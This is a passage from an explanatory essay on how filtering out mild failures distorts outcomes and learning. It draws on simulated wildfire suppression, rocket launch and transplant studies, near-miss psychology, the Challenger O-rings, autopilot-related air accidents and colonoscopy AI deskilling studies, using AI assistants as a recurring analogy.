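If crews get better at stopping mild fires, the severe share of escaped fires rises again, to 91%, even though fewer fires escape. How much the mix shifts depends on how much more likely a severe fire is to escape than a mild one. In the original example, 90% of severe fires and 5% of mild ones escape, a ratio of 18. There is one severe fire for every nine mild ones overall, but among escaped fires there are two severe ones for every mild one. If crews stopped the same proportion of both kinds, the mix would stay the same.

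Any filter that catches mild cases more easily than severe ones has this effect. If an AI tool corrects most of the small mistakes in a company's accounts and few of the large ones, the mistakes that reach the client will be worse on average, even if the tool caused none of them.

### Five million fires

In 2024 fire researcher Mark Kreider and colleagues used a computer model to estimate the size of the suppression bias. Kreider restates the findings in *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, 2026). The advantage of a simulation is that researchers can run the same fire, in the same weather and fuel, under several firefighting policies.

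Each simulated fire starts on a random day of a 150-day season, with its own sequence of winds and fuel moisture. It spreads as an ellipse that is longer and narrower in stronger wind. The model estimates severity from flame length on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3 (most severe), and anything above 2.25 counts as high severity. Kreider and colleagues simulated 1,000 ignitions for each combination of 25 dryness levels and five policies, and repeated this 40 times, for a total of 5 million fires. They then did the same for 25 levels of fuel. Each set of 25 levels represents 240 years of change.

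The simulation compares five policies, one of which is to do nothing. Under the moderate, high and maximum policies, crews reach a new fire after four hours, two hours and one hour respectively. The fire is more likely to escape if it is already large or intense when they arrive. Crews slow the fires that escape, but they have almost no effect above a certain intensity. The fifth policy, progressive suppression, concentrates on intense fire.

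Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than double the share with no suppression. Mean severity rose by about 0.2 points on the index. It would take about 102 years of either further warming or added fuel for unsuppressed fires to become that severe.

The comparison with a century of change is less certain than the existence of the bias. Kreider and colleagues took their rate of drying from a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. If the air dried half as fast, the same rise in severity would equal about two centuries of warming. Their rate of fuel accumulation comes from estimates of dead wood, which leave out the young trees that carry flames into the canopy. That rate may therefore understate the effect of a century without fire on a dry pine forest, which would make the bias look larger by comparison.

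Maximum suppression also made burned area grow faster. As conditions dried, it grew by 5.0% a year, compared with 1.8% without suppression, so it doubled in 14 years instead of 39. As fuel increased, the rates were 3.7% with maximum suppression and 0.7% without.

This happens because worsening conditions turn fires that crews can stop into fires they can't. Suppose drier weather makes 10 of the 90 mild fires in the earlier example severe. Crews now face 80 mild fires and 20 severe ones, and 22 fires escape instead of 13.5, an increase of 63%. Without crews, all 100 fires would burn both before and after the change. The number of escaped fires grows quickly from a low base, and 22 is still far fewer than 100. Kreider and colleagues argue that the speed matters anyway, because people adapt to a given amount of fire and have less time to adjust when it rises quickly.

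### Stopping the intense fires first

The name "progressive suppression" comes from taxation. A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from people who earn less, and ordinary firefighting is regressive in the sense that it removes a larger share of mild fire. Progressive suppression removes a larger share of intense fire. In the simulation, crews leave new fires alone at first, then hold back the more intense burning while milder burning spreads. In the last row of the table, which illustrates the principle with invented numbers, the severe share falls to 6%, but 86 fires burn.

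Compared with no suppression, the progressive policy lowered the share of each fire that burned at high severity by 17% across the range of dryness and 15% across the range of fuel. The drop in mean severity was like undoing 17 years of warming or 14 years of fuel accumulation.

These gains are small compared with the effect of maximum suppression, which more than doubled the high-severity share. Most of the benefit of switching from maximum to progressive suppression would come from leaving mild fires alone rather than from fighting intense ones harder. That is fortunate, because fighting intense fires is more dangerous and harder to do. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be practical, safe or possible, and that opportunities for it are shrinking as the climate dries and people build more houses in places that burn. They also found that moving from maximum to moderate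 suppression greatly reduced the bias without requiring crews to do anything new.

### A worse average but much less burning

Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of simulated fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% under no suppression. The result under maximum suppression is close to the pattern in the United States, where the Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres and the remaining 1% make up 98% of the burned area, according to *The fire suppression bias*, a summary by the researchers. The 4% is probably too low for a real forest because the simulated fuel is continuous. No river, bare rock or old burn ever stops a simulated fire, whereas some real fires would stay small even if nobody fought them.

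These figures also imply that suppression prevented nearly all the burning in the model. A simulated fire can't grow larger with crews than without them, so the largest 1% of fires under maximum suppression burned no more than the largest 1% without suppression, which made up 4% of the area burned without crews. Since the largest 1% under maximum suppression made up 91% of the area burned in that scenario, maximum suppression must have cut the total burned area by at least 95%. Even with the high-severity share doubled, only about a tenth as much forest would burn severely as without suppression.

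The simulation therefore shows that suppression leaves burned forest in worse condition, with fewer surviving trees nearby to reseed it. It does not show that suppression causes more forest to burn severely. Dry pine forests need mild fire, so removing it harms them even when severe burning also falls. Small floods, by contrast, mostly do harm, so a policy that prevented most of them and a few large ones would be almost entirely good.

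The 95% is too high for a real forest because every simulated fire starts in a forest with no history, so the model leaves out the effect of past fires on later ones. *Low intensity fires mitigate risk high intensity wildfires* found that in California's conifer forests, a recent low-intensity fire cut the risk of a high-intensity one by 64%, and that the protection lasted at least six years. Without firefighters, earlier fires would therefore partly limit later ones. In *Exploring Fire Management Strategies at the Wildland-Urban Interface*, a highly simplified model that covers 31 years, suppression lowered the average number of times a patch of land burned by only a quarter, from 1.88 to 1.41. Adding controlled burning lowered it to 0.72.

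Kreider and colleagues call their results conservative because a suppressed forest also accumulates fuel faster, which would make its fires more severe than the model shows. Leaving out past fires probably makes the model overstate how much suppression reduces burned area and understate how much it harms the land that does burn.

### Tests against real fires

Researchers cannot check the simulation against a large landscape where nobody fights fires, because crews put out some fires even in remote wilderness. Alaska and northern Canada come closest. Woodwell Climate's *Unchecked boreal forest fires are eating into our carbon budget* explains that agencies there usually focus on fires that threaten people or property. But their forests are too different from dry pine forests to serve as a control.

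Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Kreider and colleagues, but several studies bear on parts of their argument. The most directly relevant, *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* (Carter, Balch and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,295 fire lines in the southern Rocky Mountains. A fire line is a strip that crews clear of fuel to stop a fire from spreading. In 32 fires smaller than 40,500 hectares, 18% of the lines failed, compared with 43% in the four larger fires. The best predictor of whether a line held was how fast the fire was growing that day, which mattered more than the kind of trees beside the line.

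One would expect this if suppression filters out the milder fires, but the size comparison is partly circular, since a fire becomes large because lines fail. The comparison also depends heavily on the 2022 New Mexico fire that began with the Forest Service's own burning, which accounts for two-thirds of the failures in the four large fires. The failure rate in the other three is 34%, and only 16% in one of them, Cameron Peak. The data on daily growth are more persuasive, although a fire that breaks through a line will also grow faster that day.

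An earlier comparison shows that suppression removes fires that leave smaller severely burned patches. *Effects of changing wildfire management strategies* (Iniguez, Thode and colleagues, 2021) mapped 735 large fires in Arizona and New Mexico. Crews had tried to put out 493 and had lit or deliberately managed the other 242 to benefit the forest. The typical severely burned patch was about 10 hectares in the suppressed fires and 2.3 hectares in the managed ones. The largest average patch in any one fire was 7,561 hectares among the suppressed fires and 581 hectares among the managed ones.

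Managers chose which fires to let burn, so the difference does not show that the same fire would have been milder if crews had left it alone. Across the West, managed fires tended to start later in the year, burn in gentler weather and be farther from houses. This selection is a less serious flaw when testing for the suppression bias than for most questions about firefighting, because the claim is that the fires crews could safely leave alone are milder than the fires that escape. The comparison supports that claim but cannot show how large the bias is across all fires, including the thousands that crews put out within hours.

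Firefighting can also make an escaped fire milder, which the simulation does not include. Harris, Farris and colleagues (2024), in *Severity of a megafire reduced by interactions of wildland fire suppression operations*, studied the northern part of California's Dixie Fire, which burned 374,000 hectares in 2021. They mapped what crews had done, partly by interviewing people who had worked on the fire, and used a statistical model to estimate how severely each place would have burned otherwise. Where there had been no recent fire, the most effective operations, which included burning off fuel ahead of the fire in favourable weather, lowered severity by up to 12%. Less intensive work raised severity by 4%, and emergency backfires raised it by 1%.

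An earlier mild fire alone lowered severity by 38%, about three times as much as the best firefighting alone. These estimates come from one fire, and the model left 44% of the variation in severity unexplained. But they suggest that crews do more than determine which fires survive, so the bias in real forests may be somewhat smaller than in the simulation.

Trends in burned area are weaker evidence. Canadian Underwriter's *Note to clients* (2026) reports a Canadian study in which fires larger than 20,000 hectares accounted for a growing share of the area burned. According to the study, crews aim for full suppression across most of the affected parts of British Columbia and Alberta. The suppression bias would produce this pattern, but so would a warming climate that lets more fires grow very large.

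### When people see only the worst fires

Kreider and colleagues suggest that the bias also affects what people want from firefighters. In the example of 100 fires, residents hear about the 13.5 that escape, and two-thirds of those are severe. Someone judging by these fires would think that letting a fire burn usually ends in disaster, when only one in ten of the 100 would have been severe. The mistake is worse for a fire that starts in mild weather, the kind a manager might want to leave alone. If the public then demands that crews put out every fire, people will see even fewer mild ones.

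Lightning started the Tamarack Fire on a rocky ridge in California in 2021, and managers held back at first to avoid endangering firefighters. About a week later, strong winds drove it towards several communities, and it destroyed 25 structures. Many people blamed an unofficial "let burn" policy. The US Forest Service's *Researchers put the "let burn" narrative to the test* describes a search for similar cases among 940 fires between 2009 and 2020. The agency's researchers found 32, which accounted for 62% of the structures destroyed. Managers had meant to use the fire to benefit the land in only six of the 32, and those six destroyed four structures in total.

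The public was therefore judging managed fire by rare disasters, most of which were not managed fires. That supports part of the argument, but nobody in this research measured whether seeing extreme fires changed anyone's opinion. There is better evidence that opinion affects decisions. Iniguez and colleagues list perceived public pressure among the barriers to letting a fire burn, along with the weather and the support of the manager's own agency. Politicians can add to the pressure. National Forest Advocates reports that in July 2025 a US House committee approved a bill that would require federal crews to extinguish fires within 24 hours of detection.

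Severe fires can also lead people to believe that forests need more mild fire. California has had some of the worst fires in the country, and in 2022 its governor set a goal of deliberately burning 400,000 acres a year by 2025, up from about 30,000. From 2024 to 2025, the state burned 63,551 acres this way.

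## Rocket launches and near misses: what small failures teach

A mild fire helps a pine forest by burning fuel, whether or not anyone notices it, but a small mistake at work helps only if somebody learns from it. The worry about AI absorbing errors therefore depends on people and institutions learning from small failures. The evidence that they do, from rockets, hospitals and hurricanes, is too weak to support that worry.

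### The case for small losses

The phrase "strategy of small losses" comes from *Learning Through Failure* (Sitkin, 1992). Sitkin, an organisational scholar, argued that an organisation that always succeeds has little reason to look for better methods and that a large failure makes people defensive, while a modest failure gets their attention without threatening them.

Sitkin thought that only some small failures are useful. A summary by Psych Safety lists five conditions: the failure follows from a carefully planned action, the outcome was uncertain, the scale is modest, people respond quickly, and they know the field well enough to learn from what happened. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School later proposed a test, published by Corporate Rebels, in which failures should also be as small as possible but should happen in new territory, whereas Sitkin preferred a familiar field.

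Most of the mistakes an AI assistant corrects would fail Sitkin's test. A clerk who swaps two digits on an invoice isn't running a planned experiment and learns little beyond the need to check, though a run of such slips might reveal a badly designed form. Sitkin's argument applies much better to an AI that saves people from trying out uncertain ideas than to one that fixes their typing.

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made a similar case for whole societies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Nobody can foresee every danger of a new technology, so banning it until it is proven safe also prevents people from discovering its dangers and benefits through use. Wildavsky thought a society would usually be safer if it tried things on a limited scale, corrected errors as they appeared, and kept enough wealth and knowledge in reserve to cope with surprises. He accepted prevention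 where people understand a danger well and expect it to occur.

Unlike the rules Wildavsky opposed, an AI that repairs mistakes lets people go on trying things, and may encourage them to try more by making errors less damaging. But they may lose the information the errors would have given them.

### What rocket failures taught

Rocket launches are good for studying how organisations learn, because failures are hard to hide and common enough to count. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the companies and government programmes that launch rockets into orbit in *Failing to Learn?*. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, about one in eleven.

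Madsen and Desai measured learning indirectly, by relating an organisation's chance of failure at its next launch to its past successes and failures. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an event. If organisations learn from failure, those with more past failures should be less likely to fail next time, other things being equal. The model also allowed old experience to count for less than recent experience.

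Past failures lowered the chance of another, but organisations seemed to learn little from success. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failure and only 34% of what they had learned from success. At those rates, they would lose half their knowledge from failure in about six years and half their knowledge from success in about eight months. Even knowledge from failure fades faster than flood awareness does in the WetTown model.

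Organisations learned much less from small failures than from large ones. strategy+business reports that they learned poorly from small failures and also from near misses, in which only chance prevents harm. This weakens the premise of the argument about AI, because a system that absorbs minor errors and lets major ones through would mostly remove the failures that organisations learn least from.

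In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. A few months later foam came off Columbia, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to analyse small failures and near misses without waiting for a major one. This is sensible, but the launch data suggest that organisations seldom do it.

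### Finding lessons in random data

Madsen and Desai's method can indicate learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) lists Madsen and Desai's paper among several that relate performance to running totals of both successes and failures. An invented series of launches, in which every fourth one fails regardless of what anyone learns, shows the problem.

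| Launch | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |

Launches 4 and 5 both follow three successes. Launch 4 fails and launch 5 succeeds, so the failure appears to have taught something. A linear regression on these eight launches estimates that each past success raises the chance of failure by 30 percentage points and each past failure lowers it by 90. Random results produce the same pattern, because the count of past failures stays fixed until the next failure, so every stretch with the same count ends in a failure, except perhaps the last. The usual significance tests also become unreliable when an input is a running total. In Bennett and Snyder's random data, results that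 should have looked significant 5% of the time did so about half the time.

Bennett and Snyder then looked at liver transplants in the United States. With the standard method, they found strong learning from patients' deaths, but they found about twice as much when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. Their preferred test was whether a death within a day of one transplant made such a death less likely at the same centre's next transplant. Across 111,619 cases, it made such a death more likely, by about 0.74 percentage points on a base of just over 1%. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, made no clear difference.

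This is evidence only against quick learning. A hospital that spent six months investigating a death and then changed its procedures could look as if it had learned nothing. Bennett and Snyder also say that the controls in earlier studies may have reduced the bias, so Madsen and Desai's main result could still be right. Their result for small failures is, if anything, easier to believe, because they found little learning from small failures even with a method biased towards finding it.

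### Attention and other people's failures

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews studies showing that accidents on railways, in mines and at airlines also tend to reduce later accidents. The effect is strongest after recent, costly or widely reported accidents. Some of these studies use running totals too. But the stronger effect of widely reported accidents suggests that people learn more from large accidents partly because those get more attention. If so, they might learn nearly as much from a small failure that was investigated properly.

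Two findings in the review support the premise more. Banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures, perhaps because they could still see what had saved the survivors, though a near-collapse is hardly a small failure. British fertility clinics are a closer parallel to AI that removes difficulties. Private clinics could choose patients with good prospects, while public clinics had to accept harder cases and failed more often at first, but improved faster. The public clinics may have learned more from the hard cases, or they may have had more room to improve.

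People can also learn from others' failures. Airlines learned from other airlines' accidents, and railway companies with worse records than their peers learned more from those peers' accidents than from their own. Heart surgeons seemed to improve after colleagues' failed operations, but not after their own. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that surgeons blame their own failures on bad luck and other surgeons' failures on what those surgeons did. The statistical bias that Bennett and Snyder found makes past failures look helpful, so it cannot easily explain why surgeons did not seem to improve after their own. If this kind of learning is common, employees may not each have to make every mistake themselves, as long as the mistakes remain visible.

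Experiments on individuals give a clearer comparison. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) describes experiments in which people guessed which of two symbols in an invented ancient script stood for an animal. With only two options, being told a guess was wrong revealed the answer as fully as being told it was right. Yet people who had guessed wrong did worse on a later test and often could not remember their guesses. Fishbach attributes this to the sting of failure and the extra effort of working out the right answer.

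For AI, however, the more relevant comparison is between failing and being given the answer. Fishbach reports that people who try a question before seeing its answer learn more than people who see both together, which is more favorable to the premise. An assistant that supplies the answer first removes that attempt, but one that waits for an attempt before showing the correction might preserve most of the benefit. Studies of programmers can test this possibility more directly.

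### When a near miss looks like a success

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer after them. In one experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read about an earlier near miss, and that group took more risk.

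In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern with floods and hurricanes, according to Newswise. After a near miss, people chose less flood insurance, some chose none, and they were less willing to evacuate. Risk professionals responded this way as well as the general public. This casts doubt on a claim in an article for the workplace-safety association AIHA that safety professionals routinely see near misses as warnings.

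In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read about no near miss. A near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. The harmless near miss seemed to reduce precautions by making people more optimistic, without changing their general appetite for risk. In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that people who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to prepare than people who see it as a disaster they avoided.

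Most of these choices were about imaginary dangers. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state soon afterwards. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on people's decisions about Fran. Residents also had forecasts, neighbours and official orders to consider, so the effect of a near miss may be smaller outside the laboratory.

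A near miss can increase danger right afterward, even without changing anyone's beliefs about risk. In a driving simulator, people who had just had a near miss in busy city traffic were almost three times as likely to crash in the next dangerous situation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss*.

### The O-rings before Challenger

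The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated found signs of heat damage to the O-rings on seven of the 24 earlier flights. All seven flights had landed safely, and NASA and the booster's manufacturer had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the disaster.

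A safe return is some evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks each flight with damaged seals has either a 1% or a 20% chance of disaster, and considers the two equally likely. After seven safe flights, the probability that the higher figure is correct falls from 50% to 18%, and the estimated risk on the next flight falls from 10.5% to 4.5%. The engineer is right to be somewhat reassured, but 4.5% is still a very high risk for a crew, and the calculation assumes that the next flight will be like the others.

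Challenger's last flight was much colder. The evening before, the manufacturer's engineers argued against launching, but they compared only flights that had suffered damage. Those included warm days as well as cold ones, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. Adding the undamaged flights changes the picture:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
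| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. The line between the four coldest flights and the rest was drawn in hindsight, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it would have at the time. Even so, NASA had the information it needed to interpret these seven small failures. People had noticed and recorded the damage, but they did not establish what made it worse.

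### Noticed, understood and acted on

Dahlin and colleagues define learning from failure as a process in which people identify a failure, find its causes, and put a remedy in place. After a small failure, the process can stop at any of these steps. If it stops half the time at each step, people learn from only an eighth of small failures.

Under-reporting is a serious problem in hospitals, often because staff don't trust managers to look for the true cause. Their distrust has some basis. Investigators had blamed operators for 70–80% of the industrial accidents that researchers later re-examined, but the researchers found that operators had caused only 30–40%. Executives told Edmondson that perhaps 2–5% of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that 70–90% received it. Blame therefore discourages reports and leads organisations to the wrong remedy.

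Managers can help organisations notice and report problems. In a study of 33 organisations, employees were more likely to report accidents when supervisors enforced safety policies. Research on problems during NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010, described in Design World, found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Leaders may also have stressed safety when they were already worried, so their emphasis may not be the whole cause.

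An AI system that silently repairs mistakes prevents people from noticing them. It could instead record every repair and group similar ones, which might reveal patterns that no individual employee would see. Somebody would still have to find the cause and have the time and authority to fix it. Anita Tucker and Edmondson found in 2003 that nurses ran into problems and errors every day, yet their hospitals were not learning from them.

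## Skill when the automation is switched off: pilots, endoscopists and call-centre staff

Automation that corrects people's mistakes also gives them less practice, and the effect on their skill shows when the automation is switched off. Airline pilots seem to keep most of their ability to fly by hand but lose some of the thinking skills that go with it. Doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI than they had before their clinics introduced it, although studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. Call-centre staff worked faster during AI outages than they had before they started using AI.

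All three groups include people who could already do the job, so the main question is whether they lose that skill. Programmers provide better evidence on whether beginners acquire a skill at all.

### Bainbridge's two warnings

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the ones that are too hard to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than before despite having had less practice.

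Watching the machine does not make up for lost practice. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators intervene least. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and their successors will not have those skills.

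Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. She concluded that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way. This problem has little to do with skill, because even a well-practised operator will miss a fault if nothing draws attention to it.

Neither warning shows how large the effect is or whether automation does net harm. Like a levee, automation leaves passengers worse off on average only if it makes emergencies deadlier by a larger factor than it makes them rarer.

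### China Airlines 006: a fault the autopilot concealed

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. A 747 can fly on three engines, but the greater thrust on the left pushes the nose to the right, and the right wing begins to drop. A pilot flying by hand would correct this mainly by pressing the left rudder pedal.

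The autopilot was flying the aircraft but could not move the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. The three working engines could not maintain the aircraft's speed at that height, and as it slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further, until it reached its limit of about 23 degrees. Meanwhile, the crew were trying to restart the failed engine, which the manufacturer's procedures allowed only below 30,000 feet. The captain, worried about the falling speed, switched off the autopilot to lower the nose. Nobody was then correcting for the uneven thrust, and the aircraft rolled to the right, dived into cloud and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes.

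The captain regained control below the cloud, where the horizon was visible, and landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine and failed to monitor the flight instruments. It named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

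This accident is better evidence for Bainbridge's second warning than for lost flying skill, though people often cite it as an example of the latter. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pull to the right as soon as the engine failed. The autopilot absorbed that pull for several minutes, so the captain met a gradual problem all at once. The crew could still have seen some warning signs, because the wheel was turned well to the left and the instruments showed the start of the roll. It was also after two in the morning in Taipei, and the NTSB considered fatigue. Skill may have mattered more during the dive, when the crew could not make sense of their instruments.

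Ice can produce a similar failure. In January 1997 a Comair turboprop crashed near Detroit, killing all 29 people aboard. Ice had been building up on its wings while the autopilot held the plane steady. When the autopilot disconnected itself, the plane rolled out of control.

An alert that the autopilot was close to its limit might have revealed either problem while the autopilot was still on. More hand-flying practice would have done little to reveal them. An AI system could create an equivalent danger if it kept correcting the output of a failing database. Even staff who were excellent at repairing databases would then learn of the failure only when the corrections stopped working.

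### Air France 447: an open handover

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected with a warning, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. The crew never recognised the stall despite repeated warnings. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

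This fits Bainbridge's first warning much better, since a crew used to supervising had to fly by hand in a difficult and unfamiliar situation. Even so, it may not be deskilling, because the co-pilots had probably never acquired the skill. The French investigators reported that they had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently to the controls. Neither of these well-known accidents is a clear case of pilots losing an ability they once had.

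### Which flying skills last

Simulator studies test deskilling more directly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

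A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), is less reassuring about control of the aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precise landing approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total flying experience did. Budzyń's group, whose colonoscopy study is discussed below, cited this work as evidence that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

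The two findings are compatible, because a pilot who is out of practice may stray further from the ideal path and still land safely. But both studies compare pilots with different habits at one point in time, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may be better at it for reasons other than practice. A sample of sixteen pilots is also too small to show much about the weakest ones, who matter most in an emergency.

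If this pattern is right, practice at holding the aircraft steady addresses the smaller part of the problem. The skills that faded most are the ones a crew needs to notice that the automation is wrong. Pilots can practise some of these with the autopilot on, by predicting what it should do next and checking whether it does.

### Safer flights, less practice

Flying has become much safer, whatever automation has done to pilots' skills. In *Airline Safety*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39.

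Automation deserves only part of the credit for the fall in deaths, because engines became more reliable over the same period and crews got better training and alarms that warn of nearby terrain and other aircraft. In Airbus's accident statistics, jets whose computers prevent extreme manoeuvres have had fewer loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. Those jets are also newer, and the figures come from a company that sells them. Still, such a long fall in deaths would be hard to explain if deskilling had cancelled out the benefits of automation. But deskilling could have made the remaining emergencies more dangerous.

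Regulators want pilots to keep practising, but they leave much of that practice to the airlines. In the United States, a 2013 rule, which airlines had to meet by 2019, requires pilots to train in simulators for full stalls, unreliable airspeed, and departures and arrivals flown by hand. This covers much of what the Air France crew lacked. The European Union also requires training in recovering from a loss of control. For ordinary flights, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when conditions are suitable, but it sets no minimum number of hours. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

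Manual flying is harder to practise in the cruise, because aircraft between 29,000 and 41,000 feet normally fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation and rely on automatic height control. Both the China Airlines and Air France emergencies began in that range, so crews have to rehearse them in simulators. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can programme a simulator to produce an unforeseen fault.

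### Fewer growths found in Poland

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

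Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

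| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

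The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take other patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each clinic after the AI arrived. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The mix of patients may also have changed. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

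The last row of the table adds to this doubt. Detection with AI was also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors were rushing, detection would probably be lower both with and without AI, with the AI making up some of the loss. Deskilling could produce the same three numbers if the AI only partly compensated for it. A comparison with similar clinics that had no AI in those months might have settled the question, but the study did not include any.

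Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary drift does not explain the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time. The same reasoning counts against the word "deskilling" in their title, since nearly three decades of skill would have had to decay noticeably in about three months, despite regular practice on AI-off days. A change in attention is more plausible, and the researchers themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. A doctor who has started waiting for the AI to mark things may search less carefully when it is off.

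The drop measured in the study was mostly in less dangerous growths, which gives some indication of what doctors missed, if they missed anything. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost unchanged, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but these are rare enough that a modest change could go unnoticed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who no longer have to scan every frame might put that effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That would be a reasonable trade while the AI works, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń's group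 described its work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### No lasting decline in Norway or Japan

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of them did better after the AI period than before it, and three did worse.

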